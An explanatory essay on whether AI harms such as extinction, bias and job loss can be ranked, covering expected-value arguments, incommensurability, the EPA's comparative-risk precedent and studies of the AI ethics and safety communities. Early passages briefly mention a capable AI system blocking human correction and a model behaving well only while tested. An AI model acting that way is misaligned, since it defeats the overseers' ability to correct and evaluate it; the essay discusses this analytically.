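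Badly specified goals link bias to loss of control mostly by analogy, and the analogy doesn't extend to the remedy. Engineers could correct the health-care algorithm by changing what it predicted, and it had no means of stopping them. People who worry about loss of control fear that a far more capable system would prevent such a correction. An engineer who finds a better measure of medical need learns very little about that problem. Bias can also occur without a badly specified goal, for example when the training data include too few people from one group or when an official chooses to discriminate, and a system that treated every group equally could still escape control.

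Opacity is another supposed common cause. Kasirzadeh argues that methods developed for social risks can also be applied to existential ones, and gives research on understanding models as an example. Researchers concerned with social harms developed interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow. Others now study how a large model's internal calculations produce its answers, which is called mechanistic interpretability. Kasirzadeh doesn't test whether a method that reduced bias also made a powerful model easier to control.

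There are reasons to doubt that opacity links bias to existential catastrophe. A bank can replace an opaque lending model with a simple one, but nobody has a simple substitute for the most capable models. Bias also occurs in transparent systems, such as the kidney formula that disadvantages some patients, and an auditor can detect it in an opaque system by comparing error rates across groups. Tools for looking inside large models might help with both bias and existential risk, but each use would need its own evidence.

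Weak oversight is more clearly a shared cause. An organisation that nobody inspects can deploy a biased fraud detector or a dangerous model, and independent auditors with a legal right of access could expose either. Auditors can test a hiring tool for bias by comparing its decisions on thousands of applicants, because the tool can't detect an audit. But those who test an advanced model have to consider that it may behave well only during the test. One inspectorate could have the legal powers for both kinds of test, but it would need different experts for each.

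Competition also contributes to both harms. Saeri and colleagues defined it for their panel as a race that makes developers more likely to release "unsafe and error-prone systems", which fits a biased model as well as an uncontrollable one. Grey and Segerie add corporate indifference, when companies accept known risks for the sake of profit. But different organisations are competing in each case, so an agreement to slow down among the leading AI developers would do little to stop a benefits office from buying a crude fraud detector from a small supplier.

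A programme against bias is therefore most likely to reduce existential risk if it builds something both problems need, such as auditors with a legal right of access, and least likely if it corrects one hiring tool or medical formula at a time.

### How a link changes priorities

Suppose a programme that protects jobs prevents 10 units of harm directly and also lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would cause 10,000 units of harm by 0.1 percentage points.

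- Direct value: 10
- Indirect value: 0.001 × 10,000 = 10
- Total: 20

Half the programme's value is indirect, so a government that counted only the direct benefits would wrongly prefer an equally expensive programme that prevented 15 units of harm and had no effect on the chance of catastrophe. But a link between job loss and catastrophe doesn't automatically make job loss the top priority. If spending the same money on testing advanced models lowered the chance of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, it would be worth 30 units even if it prevented no present harm.

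The calculation is simple, but it depends on a figure, 0.1 percentage points, that nobody can measure. To distinguish a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from a 9.9 per cent chance, a researcher would need to compare well over a million worlds that had the programme with as many that didn't. There is only one world, and a catastrophe of this kind has never happened in it. Kasirzadeh lists quantifying accumulative risk among the open problems, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call adding numbers to their map "challenging and speculative".

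An analyst can try to estimate the figure from the separate steps of an argument. Suppose the programme lowers the chance that AI replaces nearly all human work by one percentage point. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, four more things must go wrong after AI replaces that work: people lose their influence, institutions stop serving them, the failures spread, and nobody can reverse them. The table shows the result if each of these four steps has the same probability once the earlier ones have occurred.

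| Probability of each later step | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Indirect value | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.41 percentage points | 41 units | 80% |
| 50% | 0.06 percentage points | 6 units | 38% |
| 20% | 0.0016 percentage points | 0.16 units | 2% |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows, but the indirect value in the first row is 256 times that in the last. The starting figure of one percentage point is also a guess. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

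Whether a remedy for job loss raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe can depend on which theory is right. If unemployment is dangerous because poor and angry people riot in a crisis, as in Kasirzadeh's scenario, generous cash payments make a catastrophe less likely. If it is dangerous because people lose their leverage, the same payments might do nothing, or might increase the danger by making citizens dependent on the state. The "token tax" on AI use proposed in *Position* has this problem. The paper argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose their incentive to help citizens, but it also argues that revenue from AI would weaken that incentive. A tax that paid for shares in citizens' own names might avoid the problem if the shares came with real control.

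A government can still work out how large the indirect effect would have to be to change its decision. The rival programme prevents 15 units of harm and the jobs programme directly prevents 10, so the jobs programme is better if it also lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.05 percentage points. The reduction is just above that threshold if each later step has a probability of 50 per cent, and far below it if each has a probability of 20 per cent.

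## Should AI harms be ranked at all?

A government could know exactly how much harm each programme would prevent and still have to decide whether extinction, discrimination and unemployment belong in one ranking. Some philosophers think no correct ranking exists, and critics object that a ranking gives power to whoever sets the weights. These are good reasons to distrust a single league table of AI harms, but governments can't avoid ranking harms when they set budgets, even if nobody writes the order down.

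### The case for ranking

A regulator that sends eight of its ten inspectors to test advanced models and two to audit hiring software has ranked the two tasks, even if nobody discussed it. Sending five to each would also be a ranking, since an equal split is right only if one more inspector would do about as much good on either task. Without an explicit ranking, a regulator will probably follow habit, lobbying or the latest scandal.

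An explicit ranking is also easier to criticise than an unstated one. If officials publish the assumption that 1,000 wrongful refusals of credit are as bad as one death, a rejected borrower can dispute the number.

Ranking harms badly can lead to deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem with pollution. Its scientific advisers warned in *Reducing Risk* (1990) that society would face needlessly high risks if it spent limited money on lesser problems instead of more serious ones.

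### Why extinction usually comes first

If people multiply the size of each harm by its probability, extinction tends to outweigh everything else. On Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives (0.00000001 × 10<sup>16</sup>). He suggests that anyone acting out of impartial concern for humanity should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He calls this "maxipok" and offers it only as a rule of thumb, because people also have other moral aims.

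The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill apply similar reasoning to spending on AI safety in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. Their calculation has five steps:

- Chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction within a century: 0.1 per cent, which they consider a highly conservative figure.
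- Share of that risk that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove: 1 per cent.
- Reduction in risk: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.
- Future lives at stake, on the lowest of their three estimates: 10<sup>14</sup>.
- Expected lives saved: 0.00001 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 1 billion, or 100 for every $100 spent.

By comparison, they estimate that $100 spent on mosquito nets saves 0.025 lives, which is 4,000 times fewer.

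This result depends heavily on counting future people. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same $1 billion saves 80,000 expected lives, or 0.008 per $100, about a third as many as the nets save. That is $12,500 per life, less than a thousandth of the value that American transport officials put on a life. On these figures, AI safety would be a bargain for a government even if future people didn't count, but it wouldn't be the best choice for a charity.

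Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument fails for anyone who discounts the welfare of later generations at even a modest rate. They think it still holds on the common view that it is no loss if future people are never born, because an AI takeover might leave a vast population, perhaps mostly of AI systems, whose lives could go well or badly. For AI systems, though, this reply works only if they have experiences that matter morally.

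The case for reducing existential risk can also be weaker when the risk is higher, according to a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad that Harris outlines in *Summary*. If humanity faces a 20 per cent chance of extinction in every century, it will survive four more centuries on average (0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4), not the ten million for which Earth may stay habitable. Preventing extinction now then saves a far smaller future, because another disaster will probably follow soon. The ten million centuries become relevant again if people can lower the risk permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord hopes for such a state and calls it "existential security", as Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity*.

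Longtermists themselves disagree about whether extinction should dominate. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but would also make the future 5 per cent less valuable by limiting freedom and diversity. If a free future is worth 100 units, the choice is as follows:

- Without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
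- With the world government: 1 × 95 = 95

Maxipok favours the world government, which is the worse option. The rule would be safe if nearly every possible future were either excellent or almost worthless, because then only the chance of an excellent future would matter. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that futures divide this way. A lasting dictatorship, for example, could be anywhere from terrible to good, depending on what the dictator wanted. They recommend working on who holds power and which values become permanent, as well as on survival.

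### Comparing values without a common unit

Another objection is that discrimination, lost income and death are too different to rank. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no unit measures both. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that things can lack a common unit and still be comparable. People can rank harms without saying how much worse one is than the next, or they can give a rough range. Few people would need a unit to decide that a wrongful arrest is worse than a rude reply from a chatbot.

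Some options seem impossible to rank even when the ranking doesn't require a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equal either. If they were equal, slightly improving the legal career would make it the better choice, and it doesn't seem to.

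Programmes against AI harms can present the same difficulty. Suppose one programme prevents 1,000 discriminatory refusals of credit, another saves 300 jobs, and neither seems better. Expanding the first to prevent 1,001 refusals would improve it, yet hardly anyone would then say it was better than the second. If the two programmes had been exactly equal, that improvement would have made the first one better.

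Raz concludes that such options can't be ranked. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that they can stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and Chang thinks that one small step along the line can't make comparison impossible, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think that "better" is a vague word, like "bald", so in borderline cases there is no fact about which option is better.

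A government can choose between the programmes without settling this dispute. It can pick any programme that isn't worse than another, and both programmes in the example qualify. But it needs to stick to its choice. Suppose it funds the jobs programme, switches to a credit programme that is neither better nor worse, and then switches to another jobs programme that saves 290 jobs, fewer than the first. Each step looks permissible, but the government ends up with a worse jobs programme than it started with.

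Chang adds that one thing can be better than another only with respect to something, such as fairness, economic security or a set of values taken together. Even human life and a good meal have no fixed order. A doctor who works 16 hours a day instead of 20 and spends some of the extra time on pleasant meals hasn't made a mistake about the value of life. There is therefore no general answer to whether bias is worse than job loss, though there may be an answer to whether a particular fraud detector would do more harm than a particular set of redundancies. Incomparability is a problem mainly for close decisions of this kind, and it gives no reason to doubt that extinction would be worse than 1,000 refusals of credit.

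### Many small harms and the rights of a few

Adding up harms can produce results that most people reject. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that equipment at a television station has fallen on a man, Jones, and is giving him painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks they should do so however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss comes close to what Jones is suffering.

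A ranking that adds up losses could likewise rank a trivial annoyance to billions of chatbot users above a wrongful imprisonment. Scanlon's argument blocks that result, but it doesn't show that extinction should rank lower, since each of 8 billion people would lose their life. It has more force against prioritising small reductions in extinction risk. A programme that lowers the risk by one in 100,000 improves each person's chances by only that much, which is far less than an innocent person gains from being kept out of prison.

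Greaves and MacAskill reply that people often have duties to give tiny expected benefits to many others. They mention a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a voter in a general election and someone deciding whether to reduce their carbon footprint. In a note, however, they concede that none of these people has to abandon identified victims they could have saved. A government that cuts its investigation of a benefits scandal to pay for AI safety may have to abandon such victims, so the reply only partly succeeds.

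Rights raise a separate problem, because some philosophers hold that no economic gain can override them. John Rawls objected to adding up gains and losses because one person's benefit can't compensate another person for hardship. Chang describes a more moderate view of rights, in which a duty holds until the stakes are high enough, such as when breaking it would prevent a global nuclear war. On this view, a government must not discriminate to raise economic output, but it might be allowed to restrict someone's rights to prevent extinction.

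Greaves and MacAskill point out that choosing what to fund usually doesn't violate anyone's rights, and they deny that their view could justify atrocities. A ministry that pays for model testing instead of bias audits hasn't discriminated against anyone, but it would be discriminating if it kept using a biased benefits system to save money for model testing. Rights therefore give clearer guidance on what a government must not do than on how it should divide a budget for preventing harm done by others.

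### Tiny probabilities and unreliable ones

Ranking harms by expected harm can let a remote possibility determine every decision. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble saves a million people on average, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles, and Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

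Theories that avoid fanaticism also have an awkward consequence. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of gambles that begins with a modest, guaranteed benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of success and a far larger prize. Anyone who prefers the guaranteed benefit to the last gamble must at some point reject an enormous increase in the prize because of a tiny drop in the probability.

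The probabilities may also be large enough to avoid the problem. Driving 500 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a seat belt. The one-in-100,000 reduction in risk that Greaves and MacAskill expect from $1 billion is ten times larger. This reply is weaker for individuals, because a gift of $10,000 would lower the risk by only one in ten billion if the effect is proportional to the money.

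The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more basic objection, that nobody knows the probability of extinction well enough to use it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they examine three ways to justify an estimate. The first is to use past events, as insurers do with accidents, but AI has caused nothing similar to extinction. The second is to use a theory, as physicists do when they work out the frequency of large asteroid impacts from thousands of small ones, but no comparable theory predicts technological progress and how governments will respond to it. The third is personal judgement, but in the 2022 forecasting tournament a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less.

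A good record on other questions can't show which forecasters to trust on extinction risk. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 per cent. The second could overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and around a trillion with another.

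Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of numerical estimates of extinction risk. A state has to justify its policies to those they disadvantage, such as companies that want to use openly released models. They favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

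They are right that a figure of 10 per cent carries no authority by itself. But a reader replied below their essay that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make matters worse. A government that adopts only policies that are worthwhile when the risk is negligible is in practice treating the probability as low, because it rejects every policy that is worthwhile only when the risk is substantial.

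In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. He compares the problem to a die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. What he calls belief in a star is one in six, because there is direct evidence of a star on one side. Plausibility is four in six, because the three unseen sides could also have stars. The gap between the two figures, three in six, is ignorance.

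One group of forecasters in a study that Lohn cites gave extinction by AI a 25 per cent probability. That could mean they had strong evidence, a quarter of it pointing towards extinction, and considered extinction fairly implausible. It could also mean they had almost no evidence, a quarter of it pointing that way, and could hardly rule extinction out.

Lohn's method would rank the three harms by strength of evidence with bias first and extinction last, since auditors have documented bias. All three could rank high for plausibility. Rating evidence and plausibility separately gives a minister a fairer picture than a single percentage does, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on a disaster that is plausible and has little evidence behind it.

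### One example under three rules

The order can depend on the moral rule as much as on the figures. Suppose a government can prevent any one of three harms at the same cost:

- Extinction: a 0.1 per cent chance that everyone dies, or 8 million expected deaths.
- Job loss: 10 million workers each lose a year's pay of $50,000, a total of $500 billion.
- Bias: employers and lenders wrongly refuse work or credit to 1 million people because of their ethnic background.

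A government that wants to prevent the most expected harm needs a common unit. If a death is valued at $14.2 million, the lost pay is as bad as about 35,000 deaths, and the risk of extinction is more than 200 times worse. Job loss would be worse only if the chance of extinction were below about one in 227,000. Bias has no accepted dollar value, but each refusal would have to be as bad as losing $500,000, or ten years' pay, to match the job losses, and as bad as eight deaths to match the risk of extinction. The ranking is therefore extinction, then job loss, then bias, unless refusals are far worse than most people think.

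If the government protects rights first, bias moves above job loss, because discrimination violates a right and a lawful redundancy usually doesn't. Extinction's rank depends on whether exposing people to a 0.1 per cent risk of death without their consent violates their right to life. If it does, 8 billion people have a grave complaint, and extinction comes first. If only actual harm violates a right, bias comes first. Even then, a government that lets very high stakes override rights might still rank extinction first because of the 8 million expected deaths.

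The government could instead give priority to the worst off, helping those whose lives go worst even if others would gain more in total. It must then choose whether to judge by how people's lives might turn out or by their prospects now. Judged by the worst possible outcome, extinction comes first, even at one chance in a trillion. It no longer does if the government looks at people's prospects. A 0.1 per cent risk of death is as bad as losing 0.001 × $14.2 million = $14,200, and everyone bears it equally. A dismissed worker loses $50,000. A rejected applicant may lose as much and, if discrimination has already kept them poor, may have had less to begin with.

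| Rule | Order | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Least expected harm | Extinction, job loss, bias | A much lower chance of extinction, or a very high value for each refusal |
| Rights first, if imposing a risk violates rights | Extinction, bias, job loss | A different view of which right is graver |
| Rights first, if only actual harm violates rights | Bias, extinction, job loss | Letting very high stakes override rights |
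| Worst off first, by worst outcome | Extinction, then bias or job loss | Only ruling out extinction completely |
| Worst off first, by prospects | Bias, job loss, extinction | Dismissed workers being poorer than rejected applicants |

Extinction comes first in three rows and last in one, although every row uses the same figures. Anyone who publishes a ranking of AI harms should therefore state the moral rule they used along with the data. If the order stays the same under several rules that people hold, the government can be more confident in it.

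### Ranking problems and ranking actions

In the example, each harm cost the same to prevent, which is rarely true. A funder deciding where to spend the next dollar has to rank actions, and the best action may not address the largest problem. Many funders therefore consider a problem's tractability along with its importance (how much harm it does) and its neglectedness (how little others already spend on it).

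Suppose $1 million would remove 0.001 per cent of a problem of size 1,000, or 0.5 per cent of a problem of size 10.

- Larger problem: 0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01 units of harm prevented
- Smaller problem: 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 units of harm prevented

A government could call extinction the most important AI harm and, without contradicting itself, spend its next million on correcting a biased benefits system, provided that the correction was cheap and effective enough. This would be the case if, for example, the money did five times as much good there as it would do in reducing extinction risk.

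Neglectedness matters because the easiest work usually gets done first. Suppose each doubling of annual spending removes another 1 per cent of a problem. A further $10 million a year then removes 1 per cent if the world already spends $10 million, but only about 0.014 per cent, roughly 70 times less, if it already spends $1 billion. Greaves and MacAskill admit that neglectedness is crucial to their argument. They aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world were already spending a tenth of its income on the best ways of improving the far future.

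A funder shouldn't multiply by neglectedness after estimating what the next dollar will achieve, because that estimate already reflects existing spending. A problem may also be neglected because nobody has found anything that works.

Diminishing returns are also a reason to divide the money. Once the cheapest repairs to the benefits system are finished, another million may do more good in model testing, so even a clear ranking doesn't imply that one problem should get everything. Ranking problems by size is still useful when nobody knows what works, because it shows where a successful remedy would do the most good and therefore where to pay for research.

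### What happened when the EPA ranked risks

The closest precedent comes from American environmental policy. In 1986 the EPA's head, Lee Thomas, asked about 75 senior managers and staff to compare 31 problems, from indoor air pollution to hazardous waste. The resulting report, *Unfinished Business* (1987), ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to ecosystems, and effects on welfare such as poor visibility and acid rain's damage to statues. It did not combine the four rankings, so the staff never had to weigh cancer cases against damage to ecosystems.

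EPA staff considered indoor air pollution and global warming relatively high risks and hazardous waste sites relatively low ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Comparative Risk*, opinion polls showed that the public held the opposite view. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's estimates, because Congress passed laws about the problems that worried voters and the EPA carried out those laws. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, later drew attention to the same mismatch.

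Cutting every programme near the bottom would have been a mistake. The staff had ranked only residual risk, the danger that remained after existing controls, and they acknowledged that some problems might be small because the agency was working on them. Similarly, if regular audits keep hiring software fair, the remaining bias will look minor, and a minister who stops the audits for that reason may bring the bias back.

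Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the EPA's Science Advisory Board to review the exercise. A committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers tried to merge the two health rankings into one, and the rankings for ecosystems and welfare into another. The first of the ten recommendations in its 1990 report was to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", which means ranking actions by what they would achieve. The committee also told the EPA to care as much about ecosystems as about human health, which is a value judgement that data on pollution can't prove or disprove.

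Risk ranking spread quickly. Konisky, in *Comparative Risk Projects*, describes how federal, state and city governments took it up to help direct their spending. The EPA's own budget was harder to change because it depended largely on the laws the agency had to implement, and the committee could only urge the agency to use whatever discretion it had. People who wanted a cost-benefit test for every environmental protection also cited the 1987 report in support, which its authors may not have expected. Such a test shows whether one rule's benefits justify its costs, but it doesn't show whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

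Opponents questioned both the science and the idea of ranking. EPA Journal (1991), the agency's magazine, published a debate over whether enough was known to compare such different risks. Many environmental groups distrusted the calculations and saw them as an excuse to tolerate pollution. The two sides met at a conference in Annapolis, Maryland, in November 1992, and *Worst things first?* (Finkel and Golding, 1994) collects the papers.

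The book compares the EPA's approach with three alternatives. Barry Commoner wanted to prevent pollution at its source instead of deciding which pollution to control first. Robert Bullard argued for environmental justice, since a national total can hide heavy pollution in poor and Black neighbourhoods. Nicholas Ashford wanted policy to encourage cleaner technology. Similarly, an AI developer can design a system to be fair from the start, an auditor can examine who is harmed by its errors, and a government can fund research that makes both safety and fairness cheaper.

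Finkel and Golding found surprising limits to the use of quantitative risk assessment for fine-grained decisions, and strong political and social opposition to relying on it alone. Part of that opposition was about the power of a few dozen officials and advisers, who had to take a view on questions that aren't scientific, like whether a cancer is worse than a birth defect. The experts in the AI Delphi study, most of them from Europe or North America, had similar influence over which harms looked most serious.

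The public's order may not have been better. Global warming shows that the public can overlook a slow danger that specialists have noticed. James Hammitt, the director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, and that AI causes so much concern because people don't understand it or feel in control of it. If he is right, the public may overrate the chance of extinction. But people can also fairly object to having no control over a danger that a few companies impose on everyone, and an estimate of expected deaths leaves out that objection.

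Without an explicit ranking, whoever writes the budget still decides which harms take priority, and may never have to explain why. Dividing the work is a better safeguard. Specialists can estimate how many people each programme would protect and how sure they are of the estimate. Elected representatives can hear from the people at risk and decide how much a death, a lost career or a discriminatory refusal should count. Publishing the ranking under several sets of weights would let anyone see which decisions depend on the evidence and which on value judgements.

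## Can people who rank the harms differently work together?

Publishing a ranking under several sets of weights won't persuade everyone to accept the same ranking. People who put extinction first still share legislators, newspapers and some funders with people who put bias or job loss first. Cooperation is easier if attention to one harm doesn't reduce attention to the others, and if some policies are worth backing under any ranking.

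### Does talk of extinction distract the public?

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, repeated an old complaint in an interview for Mills's *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (2026). He agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse but feared that the worry was crowding out everything else. His main example was jobs. Governments could encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, but he thought nobody would discuss such policies if the panic was all about AI killing everyone.

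The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes a similar view. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) receives. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors more bluntly demanded that people stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial.

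"Attention" in these complaints can mean what the public worries about, what journalists cover, or what governments and foundations pay for. The best experimental evidence concerns the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and 1,500 of them British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats from AI. Another read about present harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

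Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. The table shows how much the headlines about existential threats changed the average ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that three or four would look statistically significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. The last column shows whether each effect remained significant after correcting for this.

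| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
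| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for those harms would be negative. Only one is, and that effect disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question in June with a larger sample. The February result suggests instead that alarming headlines about extinction make people slightly more worried about AI in general. In June, every group, including the one that had just read about existential threats, still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

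Participants in the experiments rated the potential impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks. On a scale that stops at 10, they couldn't show that the death of everyone would be thousands of times worse than a wave of biased decisions, so the ratings can't show how people would rank the harms if they had to choose.

They also don't test the scarcity that worries Mollick. A participant could give both harms a 9, but newspapers have limited front-page space and ministers have limited budgets. Reading five headlines is also a much weaker influence than months of news coverage. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim is false. Gilardi's conclusion in a University of Zurich announcement was more modest. He said that public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

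### What happened to news coverage, laws and funding

News articles about harms from AI have mentioned economic risks more often than extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported such harms between January 2022 and October 2024. Economic risks, including job loss, appeared in 25.3 per cent of them, discrimination and bias in 13.0 per cent and existential risk in 7.24 per cent. A language model sorted the articles, and in a test it put about 15 per cent of the harms into a plainly wrong category. Errors on that scale might change the order of two similar figures, but are unlikely to explain why economic risks appeared more than three times as often as existential ones.

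These shares still can't rule out distraction. The average covers almost three years, so it could hide a few weeks in mid-2023 when extinction stories displaced other stories. Bias might also have received more than 13 per cent of the coverage if nobody had mentioned extinction. To find out, a researcher would have to compare similar newspapers, or similar weeks, with and without a burst of extinction stories.

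The record on legislation is mixed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, issued five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction, covered bias, privacy and job displacement as well as dangerous capabilities. When President Trump revoked it in January 2025, both camps lost provisions they wanted. The strongest evidence of distraction comes from international meetings. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risks were mainly about catastrophic ones, and the scientific report that grew out of the summit no longer includes bias as a topic. The summit's organisers argued that existing international and national bodies were better placed to deal with bias and job loss. This division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but the EU has postponed its rules for hiring software until December 2027.

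Grants to prominent critics of present harms continued after the extinction statement. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Ten American philanthropies announced in November 2023 that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on the public, with an emphasis on present harms. These figures show no immediate collapse in funding, but these groups might have received even more if extinction had stayed out of the news. The figures also come from a few American foundations and cover only the first months after the statement.

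The evidence so far gives little support to the claim that worrying the public about extinction makes people care less about bias or jobs. The claim is more plausible for a two-day summit or a report of limited length, where adding one subject usually means leaving out another. People who want to cooperate could start by negotiating what to cover in those settings instead of asking each other to keep quiet.

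### How separate the research communities are

Researchers could help reconcile these priorities, but the AI ethics and AI safety communities seldom discuss each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each community. They took the ethics papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. AI safety has no comparable conference, so they combined peer-reviewed work with preprints from 35 laboratories and individual authors.

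They used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, as a judge. It read each paper and gave two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly the paper discusses the other field's positions. Integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields in one framework. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high, which gives four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
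| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | Works within one field and ignores the other |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | Mentions both sets of concerns but avoids the disagreements |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | Discusses the disagreements and looks for joint work |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | Tries to discredit the other field |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of the papers the model could read in full. This is less worrying than it sounds, because a paper on fairer mortgage decisions has no particular reason to discuss loss of control. Open hostility is rare, at less than 1 per cent of papers. Ethics papers are about four times as likely as safety papers to show it (1.48 per cent against 0.34 per cent).

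The small numbers also depend on who classifies the papers. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves, including all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. Agreement was only moderate at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check. They checked only 100 of the papers that the model had classified as disengaged. If one in every hundred of all the papers in that group were actually a bridging paper, there would be about 34 more, which would raise the total by more than half but still leave bridging rare.

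Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They mapped the links between the 4,564 authors who had written at least two of these. On their measure, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 per cent of possible pairs of one safety and one ethics author, compared with 21.5 per cent when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

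They also call the connection between the fields fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of the concentration therefore comes from a few prolific people linking the network, as happens in any scientific field, and only a little comes from the division between safety and ethics. The division is also less strict than the 83.1 per cent figure suggests, because 51 per cent of the authors in the network had used keywords from both fields in their papers.

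Roytburg and Miller trace the separation to two complaints. Ethics researchers make the distraction argument, and some engineers reply that ethics researchers call for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what anyone should build. Neither study tests whether these complaints cause the separation. Having different university departments, employers and funders could also keep the two groups apart, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that money and lobbying, which they didn't examine, may be the main reasons for open conflict. More joint conferences would help researchers who haven't met, but would do much less for those competing for the same grant.

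### Replacing "near-term" and "long-term"

People often describe the two camps as caring about "near-term" and "long-term" AI. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels combine four separate questions:

- Capabilities: does the problem come from today's AI or from much more advanced systems?
- Impacts: do the effects come soon or far in the future?
- Certainty: how well do people understand the problem?
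- Extremity: how large could the harm be?

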